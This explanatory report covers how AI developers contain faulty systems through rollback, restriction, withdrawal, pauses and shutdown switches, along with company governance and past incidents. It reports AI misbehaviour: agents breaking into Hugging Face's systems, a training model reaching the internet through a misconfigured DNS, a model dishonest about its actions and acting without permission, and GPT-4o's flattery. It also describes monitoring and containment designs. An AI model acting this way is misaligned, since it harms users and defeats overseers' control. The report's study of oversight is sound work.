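# How companies respond when an AI system malfunctions or becomes dangerous

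## What can a company do when its AI system misbehaves?

Companies cannot foresee everything their artificial intelligence (AI) systems will do, because most current systems learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some faults appear only after the public starts using the product. The company must then decide whether to leave the system running, limit it, go back to an earlier version, retrain it or switch it off. Leaving a dangerous system in service can hurt people, but shutting one down without good cause takes a working service from people who depend on it.

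### Basic terms

A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is a model plus whatever the company builds around it, such as a chat window, filters and standing instructions. Weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor, with little human input. Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally by customers or internally by the company's own staff and systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines most of these terms in much the same way. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or could have, by behaving in a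 way its maker did not intend.

The right response depends on what has gone wrong. In a malfunction, the system fails to work as its developer or user intended. Any user can run into it, so blocking particular people does little good. In cases of misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, so the obvious first step is to block that person's account. A company may also discover a dangerous ability in testing, before anyone has come to harm. It must then weigh the certain drawbacks of acting against a harm that may never happen. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

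### The options

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was the first systematic account of what a developer can do if its AI system misbehaves after release, and it found very little earlier public work on the subject. It was written for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A companion paper from the same institute, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), examined the voluntary promises that leading developers had made in July 2023 and found that they included little on monitoring and incident response after release.

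O'Brien and colleagues sort the tools into limits on who may use a model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, with shutdown as the most extreme option. Developers can combine these tools. The table adds measures that act on the model itself or on its successors. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a model that runs on the company's own servers.

| Response | What it stops | What keeps running | Speed | Cost to users |
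|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Nothing by itself | Everything, including the fault | Hours | Some privacy |
| Restriction: limits on features, users or tools | The risky part of the service | The rest of the service | Minutes to days | Lost features, harmless requests refused |
| Rollback: return to an earlier version | Faults that arrived with the new version | The service, on an older model | Hours to days | Recent improvements |
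| Retraining: further training, or training again from an earlier point | The unwanted behaviour, if the training works | Whatever version the company leaves in service meanwhile | Days to months | Possible new faults |
| Withdrawal: removal from all users, for a time or for good | All customer use | Internal use and training, unless the company stops those too | Minutes to hours | The whole service |
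| Pause: a temporary stop to training, testing or internal use | Work on the model inside the company | Products already in customers' hands | Hours | Later improvements |
| Deletion of the weights | Any further use of the company's own copies | Copies held elsewhere | Hours to days | The service, permanently |

### A worked example

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a customer-service assistant on its website for questions about orders, refunds and opening hours. The chain rents the model from a developer, which runs it on its own servers. The assistant handles 40,000 conversations a day. After the developer updates the model, the assistant starts giving dosage advice, and about ten customers a day read that they can take twice the safe amount of a painkiller.

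The developer can monitor the system more closely to find out whether the complaints are real and how often the fault occurs. It can search the logs, run new tests on the live model and collect reports from users. This takes a few hours, which are worth spending to learn what to fix, but a week of monitoring alone would let through about seventy dangerous answers.

Next, the developer or the chain can restrict the assistant by adding a filter that blocks any conversation that mentions a medicine by name. Such a filter might stop nine of the ten dangerous answers each day, but also turn away 1,000 people who only wanted to know whether their prescription was ready. Other restrictions work poorly for this fault. Blocking accounts fails because the customers are asking in good faith, and capping questions per hour fails because one question is enough to get a bad answer. Both would make more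 sense against a single person pressing the assistant for poisoning advice.

The company can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model with each conversation. OpenAI tried this first in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flatter users excessively. Simon Willison's weblog quoted an OpenAI employee who described a changed system message that had gone out overnight. A company can change the prompt quickly because it doesn't have to change the model's weights. But since the weights stay the same, the tendency may remain in the model and return when a customer words a question differently.

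Rollback would completely remove the fault from the pharmacy's assistant if the update introduced it. OpenAI released the faulty GPT-4o update on 25 April and began to roll it back on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people were exposed to the fault even in three days. An older version may also share the fault. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power, and its developer will not restore any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same.

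Rollback is harder for agents, because they act on the world between the update and the rollback. If the pharmacy's assistant could also place orders, restoring the old model would not bring back parcels already in the post. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats rollback as a recovery procedure that the operator tests in advance. The operator keeps the earlier configuration, the matching tool versions and a snapshot of the agent's memory, and prepares transactions that offset what the agent has done in outside systems. Some actions cannot be undone, and the paper advises identifying those before switching on the new version and controlling them more strictly.

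None of these steps has repaired the updated model. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the spread of harm, from remediation, which deals with the cause. Retraining is a form of remediation. The developer might train the model on examples in which it declines to discuss doses and sends the customer to a pharmacist. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model for answers that people rate well. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability. The developer then has to test whether the repair holds when questions are worded unusually and whether it has damaged anything else, such as the accuracy of the assistant's answers about refund rules. Until this work is finished, the pharmacy has to use another version or go without the assistant.

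Withdrawing the system stops the dangerous answers at once, but it also stops the other 39,990 conversations. If the chain's telephone lines can take 5,000 extra calls a day, about 35,000 customers go without an answer, and a few of them may have had an urgent question. Withdrawal is therefore a poor choice when a rollback is available, but a good one if the earlier version gives the same advice or if nobody can yet tell how far the fault extends.

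The developer has choices short of withdrawing the model from everyone. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists increasingly severe steps for hosted platforms: slow a customer's access, suspend that customer, retire a model version after notice, and close the platform under specified catastrophic conditions. Suspending the pharmacy chain would protect the chain's customers but would not help a clinic that had built its own assistant on the same faulty update.

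Pausing training does not change a model that is already in use. The developer may find that the bad advice came from a batch of training data that it is also using to train its next model. If it stops that training run, the pharmacy's assistant will still give customers bad advice unless the developer also takes one of the other steps. A pause matters more when tests reveal a dangerous ability before release, since there is no public product to withdraw. The pause then has to cover internal deployment as well, or the company's own agents may continue to run on the model.

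Deleting the weights would be excessive for the pharmacy, because leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and a deleted model can't return to service or help engineers find out what went wrong. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends quarantining the faulty component and recording what derives from it before deleting it. Fully retiring a system also takes more than deleting one file. *Statement 41* of an Australian government standard requires agencies to wipe servers and storage and end cloud services, while keeping compliance records for later audits.

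Some companies mention deleting a model in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which risks require which safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that mentions taking the model off the market or deleting it "as a last resort". The paper gave that framework low marks on this point for not specifying what would trigger either step.

### Preparing for the decision

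How quickly a company can use these tools depends largely on what it arranged beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-stage cycle from computer security.

In the preparation stage, the developer works out what could go wrong and decides which signs will trigger a response and who may order it. It then monitors the system, separates real alarms from false ones, and, where needed, escalates concerns to someone with the authority to act on them. In the execution stage, it restricts or shuts down the system and notifies customers and, in serious cases, government agencies and other developers. In the follow-up, it repairs the model, tests it with outside help if possible, decides whether to restore service, and investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem.

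O'Brien and colleagues' most practical advice is that a developer and its customers should agree in advance on whether an earlier model, ordinary software without AI, or human staff will take over if something goes wrong. The pharmacy could keep its old menu of fixed questions ready and train staff to take the calls about medicines. The developer would warn customers in safety-critical work first, and might leave a short list of them connected while it cut off everyone else. A contract that promises minimum uptime can lead a developer to restore a dangerous model too soon, so they suggest an exception for emergencies. They also concede that for some uses it would be safer to limit the AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.

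A fallback makes shutting down an AI system less disruptive, so the developer can act on weaker evidence of a problem. If a pharmacy's customers would barely notice a day without its AI assistant, the developer can shut the assistant down on evidence that might not justify doing so if the pharmacy had no fallback.

Automatic triggers are useful because they can act faster than people. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in under an hour because of a software fault, and O'Brien and colleagues use this example to show how little time people may have to react. A filter also has to act quickly, to block a dangerous answer before the customer reads it. But an automatic trigger covers only the dangers its designers expected, and it can fail completely, as one did in September 2026. If it is too sensitive, it shuts down a working service or raises so many alarms that staff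 stop taking them seriously. O'Brien and colleagues propose a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown, and they would let people order either manually.

Practice has lagged behind this advice. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still says existing incident-response models are poorly suited to the risks of frontier AI, and calls for tested playbooks and joint exercises between those who build models and those who deploy them.

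### Where the model runs

Everything so far assumes that the developer can reach the model, which is true when the model runs on the developer's own servers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor use, set rate limits, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model.

When a customer builds a product on a developer's model, each company controls only part of the system. A pharmacy chain, for example, can take its assistant off its website, but it has to rely on the developer to change the model, and the developer may not know which products a change will break. Some business partners hold the model's weights themselves, so the developer needs a contract that requires them to make its corrections.

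If the model that drives a car runs on a computer in the vehicle, the manufacturer has to deliver a new version to each car, and it may not be able to reach some of them. The manufacturer also can't shut the model off while the car is moving at speed. The car must first hand control to the driver or come to a safe stop, so the manufacturer has to build in that fallback before a fault appears.

A company that publishes a model's weights loses control of every copy that someone else makes. Anyone can download the model, run it on a private machine, change it and pass it on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional, because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back after publishing them. A repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude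 open models from their framework for this reason.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it. Android Authority reports that they then put copies back on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models.

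Bengio and colleagues nonetheless consider removal from such sites a significant barrier to casual bad actors, though a determined one can find a copy elsewhere. Cloud companies can also intervene, because most large-scale AI services run on rented data centres. A provider can shut down a harmful deployment on its own machines even when the weights are public, but it cannot shut down a copy on private hardware.

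A developer that cannot recall a model also cannot take it away from users without good cause. If the pharmacy chain had downloaded the weights, it could keep using its assistant even if the developer withdrew the model. It could also keep its customers' data on its own premises and go back to last month's version whenever it liked, but it would have to notice the dangerous advice on its own.

So a company that releases a model's weights has to make most of the decision before release. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers at or near the frontier first offer a model through a service they control, and publish the weights only after a sufficient period without substantial harm. During that period, they can still roll back or withdraw the model.

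## Who inside an AI company decides, and by what rules?

Someone must have the authority to order a rollback or a withdrawal. OpenAI has publicly described most of its chain of command. Its researchers and automatic monitors can stop an experiment without higher approval, but its chief executive decides whether to release a model and how much risk to accept.

### From the first alarm to the board

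If an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs starts probing a network it has no permission to enter, software will probably detect it before any engineer does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company set up after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

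The teams therefore don't have to prove that the agent is dangerous before they stop it. This is sensible for research, where a false alarm wastes some computing time and delays a result. But the rule is slow for an agent that works at machine speed, because the agent could keep going for about an hour before anyone had to pause it. Knight Capital lost its $440 million in less time.

Once someone decides to stop the agent, it stops quickly. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that authorises research jobs. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the servers that run the models check with Control Room whether a job may continue, and a cancelled job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself breaks down, the servers refuse every request, so no job runs unchecked. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports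 that either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop. OpenAI has not disclosed how often jobs have been stopped this way or how many of the stops were false alarms, so outsiders can't tell whether the system is too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

Staff can also lose access to a model they already use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because it had failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

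Decisions about released models go higher in the company than decisions about experiments, because withdrawing ChatGPT would affect hundreds of millions of people, while stopping an experiment inconveniences only a few researchers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for its most severe risks, assigns the review to a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several departments. The group reads one report on what a model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. It may then recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards. If a severe danger develops quickly, the group can fast-track its review while its chair arranges an immediate response with the company's leadership.

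The group makes the final decision on whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, but on almost everything else it can only advise. The chief executive, or a person he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and makes the final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which in the framework's words has no ability to "filibuster". A chief executive warned about a profitable model has to weigh the warning against the company's growth, which he is also responsible for.

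Only the board ranks above him. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says the committee supposedly has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. OpenAI describes a looser process for routine reviews. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release to customers, but *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The committee also needs to hear about a release beforehand, because afterwards it can only order a withdrawal, which is harder than a delay.

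OpenAI has also changed who prepares the evidence. In late July 2026 it dissolved its Preparedness team, which had assessed the gravest risks, and divided the work among other teams. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian report relaying the Financial Times, notes that the framework stayed in force. Spreading the work may bring safety staff closer to the engineers whose models they assess. But no team now works only on the gravest risks, and a team that does is more likely to press an unwelcome warning.

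Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives its internal committees more formal power than advisory bodies have. Under its 2025 framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, committees such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan.

### What sets OpenAI's rules in motion

OpenAI's most detailed rules about who decides do not apply to most malfunctions. The *Preparedness Framework* covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The pharmacy assistant's dosage advice would fall far below that threshold, as did GPT-4o's flattery. The 2025 version also moved persuasion out of the framework and into the company's other policies.

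OpenAI's framework sets two danger levels for the risks it covers. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient.

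OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But on 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have critical hacking abilities, and it did not announce that it would revise the framework until 18 August. In the meantime, it let some training and testing of Astra go ahead under its strictest security and held back the rest. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI wrote those requirements itself and judged whether each job met them, though it could argue that the requirements satisfied the condition for continuing.

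The rules are weaker once a model is on the market. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework commits it to checking the information and reviewing the safeguards, but sets no deadline and does not commit it to withdrawing the model. The 2025 version also gave less priority to safety drills, in favour of continuous attempts to break the safeguards. These attempts can expose a weak filter, but they don't test whether the chief executive can be reached at night or whether customers have a fallback.

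Discretion can also make a company more careful than its rules require. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Neither fault is among the three dangers for which the framework sets thresholds: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The case does not show whether OpenAI would also cancel a model that served its users well but endangered other people.

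### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once had a stricter rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. The rule required a pause even if the company lost sales.

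Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic will no longer stop developing a model it classes as dangerous if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety plans, and Risk Reports, some of which go to outside reviewers.

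Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The company had hoped that its policy would lead other developers to adopt similar ones, which governments would later turn into law. Some of this happened, but competitors did not all accept the same limits. If Anthropic paused alone, customers could move to a rival's equally dangerous model, and the public would be no safer.

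In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits earlier versions of the policy with improving safeguards and prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But he argues that Anthropic has now basically given up on hard commitments and will instead decide case by case whether its own arguments are good enough. In a follow-up post, he says that many people made important decisions based on the old promise, and he reads the new policy as a plan that the company can change at any time. He also cites Peter Wildeford, who argues that voluntary self-governance will have largely failed if Anthropic does not follow the rules it recommends to everyone else, at least while it is ahead.

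The critics have the stronger case about the pledge itself. Competition was the most predictable reason for wanting to break it, so a pledge that gives way to competition offers little protection when it matters most. Anthropic is more persuasive in arguing that pausing alone would achieve little against a danger that rivals also create. But that argument is much weaker when the danger comes from Anthropic's own system, such as an agent that has started attacking other companies' computers, because stopping that agent prevents harm whatever competitors do.

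Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, with versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 all taking effect between April and May 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to how the company reviews such reports. A company can use revisions like these to correct a threshold that turned out to measure the wrong thing, or to move a limit as its models approach it. An outsider needs to compare versions to find out which has happened.

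### The rules side by side

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the early policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved insufficient. The later versions from OpenAI and Anthropic differ more.

| Point | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.0, February 2026 |
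|---|---|---|
| What prompts a review after release | Reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working | A regular Risk Report, every three to six months |
| Who signs off | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The chief science officer and chief executive, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust able to veto large advances |
| Withdrawal or pause | Withdrawal possible; a halt to development promised at the Critical level | Both possible; the earlier pledge to pause dropped |
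| If a rival is less careful | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under set conditions | Anthropic may keep developing a dangerous model if a rival has released a comparable one |
| Who outside the company learns of it | The public, through test results for major releases, with redactions | The public, through redacted Risk Reports, and outside reviewers |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company. Its veto, which thezvi counts among the policy's more important commitments, gives a say to people who do not profit from a release. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent outside the board.

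OpenAI's rule on rivals has more conditions than Anthropic's. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with the same dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition keeps OpenAI from dropping to the rival's level, but OpenAI's minimum still depends on the least careful competitor. If that competitor removes half its safeguards, OpenAI may remove some of its own and still be the more careful of the two.

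Under an older, simpler rule, OpenAI said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The company replaced that rule in 2025. Some experts praised the new version's clearer risk categories and its attention to newer dangers, such as models that evade their safeguards, while others raised concerns about the change.

### Safety cases for training

Frameworks that test a finished model come too late for an agent that breaks out during training. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that its largest training runs should continue only with a safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or release.

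A safety case replaces a general assurance with specific claims that others can challenge. For example, OpenAI might claim that a model in training cannot reach the internet. It would argue that a sandbox limits what the model can do, a virtual machine separates it from the host computer, and network restrictions isolate the whole cluster. As evidence, it could show that teams of its strongest models had tried to break out and failed. A reviewer could then ask whether a single mistake would defeat all the barriers at once.

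Such a mistake had occurred eight days before the proposal. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. A safety case that relied on network isolation would have been wrong, but a written one would at least have helped OpenAI find every other run that depended on the same assumption.

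By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to Raj. The requirement covers much more than the largest runs. It also creates a risk that researchers will copy an old argument into each new application and reviewers will approve it without reading it. thezvi was not sure that OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thought that carrying it out in full would be a great improvement on current practice.

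Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives an example of such an argument for a company's most capable models. It addresses one danger, that a model might secretly work against its developer, through eight main claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that catastrophic harm from known kinds of misbehaviour is likely to be prevented. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models might behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Several claims use terms such as "somewhat unlikely", so readers still have to decide how unlikely a catastrophe must be before work can continue.

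*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for a rethink of the foundations of AI safety cases, and defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. An argument that holds for a sealed training cluster therefore does not carry over to an agent with access to a company's email. It also matters who reviews the argument. A nuclear operator has to convince a regulator that earns nothing from the power station. If OpenAI's own staff approve its safety cases, writing them improves the company's reasoning, but the company still makes the decision.

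### Which rules bind anyone?

Some of these rules are now legal requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, according to TensorFeed. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment before releasing a model. Developers still have considerable freedom in setting their thresholds.

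In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond those laws. OpenAI can change these additional practices through its own procedure, in which the advisory group makes a recommendation and leadership decides.

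Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, NDTV Profit reported. They agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. An auditor could check whether staff paused a job when the rules required it, and safety staff could report to the board committee without going through the chief executive. For OpenAI, which already has such a committee, the auditor would be the larger change. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk little more than embarrassment.

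Companies have also begun to ask for limits that apply to their rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. Anthropic has promised a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should not build more powerful systems until they can show sufficient safeguards, starting with reliable monitoring. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave as one reason for common standards that its own September pause had hurt it competitively.

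A common standard would stop companies from using a less careful rival as an excuse, but only if someone other than the companies can enforce it. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, made that case on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which called for mandatory national safety requirements. The accord that OpenAI signed twenty days later is voluntary.

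## What have companies done with faulty AI products?

Most of the faulty AI products that made headlines between 2016 and 2025 fell far below the danger thresholds in the safety frameworks. They produced insults, flattery or embarrassing pictures, and their makers had no written rule for how to respond. The companies usually acted within days and kept the product on the market in some form.

### Four embarrassing chatbots

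Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to study how a program could learn from conversation. Some users quickly got Tay to post racist, sexist and xenophobic messages. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016) that Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised two days after the launch. Lee said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious users. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) class the shutdown as permanent in *What Comes After Harm?*.

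Withdrawing Tay did the public little harm, because it was a research project that nobody needed for their work. Blocking the worst accounts would have been a milder response, but other users could have tried the same trick the next day.

In February 2023, Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing Chat, gave hostile and erratic answers. Because this happened mostly in long conversations, Microsoft kept the chatbot running but limited how long a conversation could last. The limit also cut off people who had a harmless reason for a long conversation.

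Google switched off a single feature of its chatbot, Gemini, after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. The feature, added in early February 2024, generated images, including images of people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explains that Google had tuned it so that a request for football players, for instance, would show people of various ethnicities. The tuning did not account for requests where such variety was plainly wrong, and Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Both faults came from Google's attempts to avoid the failings of earlier image generators.

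Users noticed problems with Gemini's image generator soon after its launch, but the criticism grew loud only in the third week, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. On 22 February, during that week, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. The rest of Gemini kept working. Google promised extensive testing before turning the feature back on, and later restored it. By August 2025, Google was advertising a new image editor for Gemini with generated pictures of people (Sharon and Brichtova, *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade*, 2025).

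In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, published antisemitic posts. xAI deleted posts, changed the chatbot's instructions and kept the product. These changes addressed one kind of output, and in January 2026 Grok caused another scandal with sexualised images.

### OpenAI and GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled back, removed, restored and then retired GPT-4o within ten months. It has described the first of these decisions in unusual detail, including the doubts it overrode.

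OpenAI updates models like GPT-4o with further training that rewards high-scoring answers. For the April 2025 update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often points to a real mistake, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

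Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. But some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off. They didn't name flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for a while, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured it.

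OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's unease. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the hands-on checks. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, is more sympathetic. It estimates that a company has to weigh hundreds of signals before a release. It also points out that odd models are common and that testers can easily talk themselves into or out of a bad impression. If a company blocked every update that felt odd to somebody, it would also block many good ones.

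But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn users' approval and then measured whether users approved of it. A model that had learned to flatter users would pass such a test as easily as one that had improved. The expert testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number suggests.

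OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend after the update's release and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and began a rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. It then promised to treat behaviour such as flattery and unreliability as a reason to block a release, even when the measurements look good. It also promised to add tests for flattery and to consider letting volunteers try some updates first.

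In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced a newer model, GPT-5. It restored GPT-4o after users protested, then retired the model in February 2026.

The protests are good evidence that the removal hurt people who had grown used to GPT-4o and still wanted it. But they are poor evidence about whether the model was good for those people, because someone who had come to depend on a flattering chatbot would object at least as loudly as someone who used it to draft letters. OpenAI had already written in May that many people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that it needed to treat this use with great care. In both April and August, users' preferences helped decide whether a model was in service. Restoring GPT-4o gave users about six more months with it, a transition that OpenAI could have offered from the start.

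### The cases side by side

| Case | What went wrong | First action | Option chosen | Who pressed for it | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Racist and sexist posts | Within 24 hours of launch | Withdrawal | The public | No |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Hostile answers in long conversations | Within days | Restriction: shorter conversations | Users and the press | It never left |
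| Gemini images of people, 2024 | Historically inaccurate images, harmless requests refused | About three weeks after launch, in the week the criticism spread | Restriction: one feature switched off | Users and the press | Yes |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery | Two days after full release | New system prompt, then rollback | Users, and OpenAI's own monitoring | The earlier version did, within about a day |
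| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | Within days | Posts deleted, instructions changed | The public | It stayed on the market |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | No new fault | Not applicable | Withdrawal of the model | OpenAI itself | Yes, after protests, until February 2026 |

No court or regulator ordered the first action in any of these cases. The companies acted once users had seen the fault and posted it online. Microsoft withdrew Tay, which nobody relied on. When a fault appeared in a product with many regular users, the company looked for a way to stop the fault without withdrawing the whole product.

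This fits O'Brien and colleagues' advice to match the response to the fault, but companies may also be doing the least that will end the bad publicity. The two explanations predict different responses to faults that the public can't see, but hardly any of the famous cases involve such faults.

### Why organisations give up on AI systems

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana et al., 2024) covers a wider range of systems, including tools for hiring, policing, health care and the allocation of state benefits. In all 40 of its cases, critics had called on an organisation to stop using an algorithm, whether or not the organisation did so. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time of the study. Johnson, Moharana and their colleagues chose the cases from three incident databases, earlier research, and suggestions from activists and academics. They built a timeline for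 each case from news reports, court documents and other public sources.

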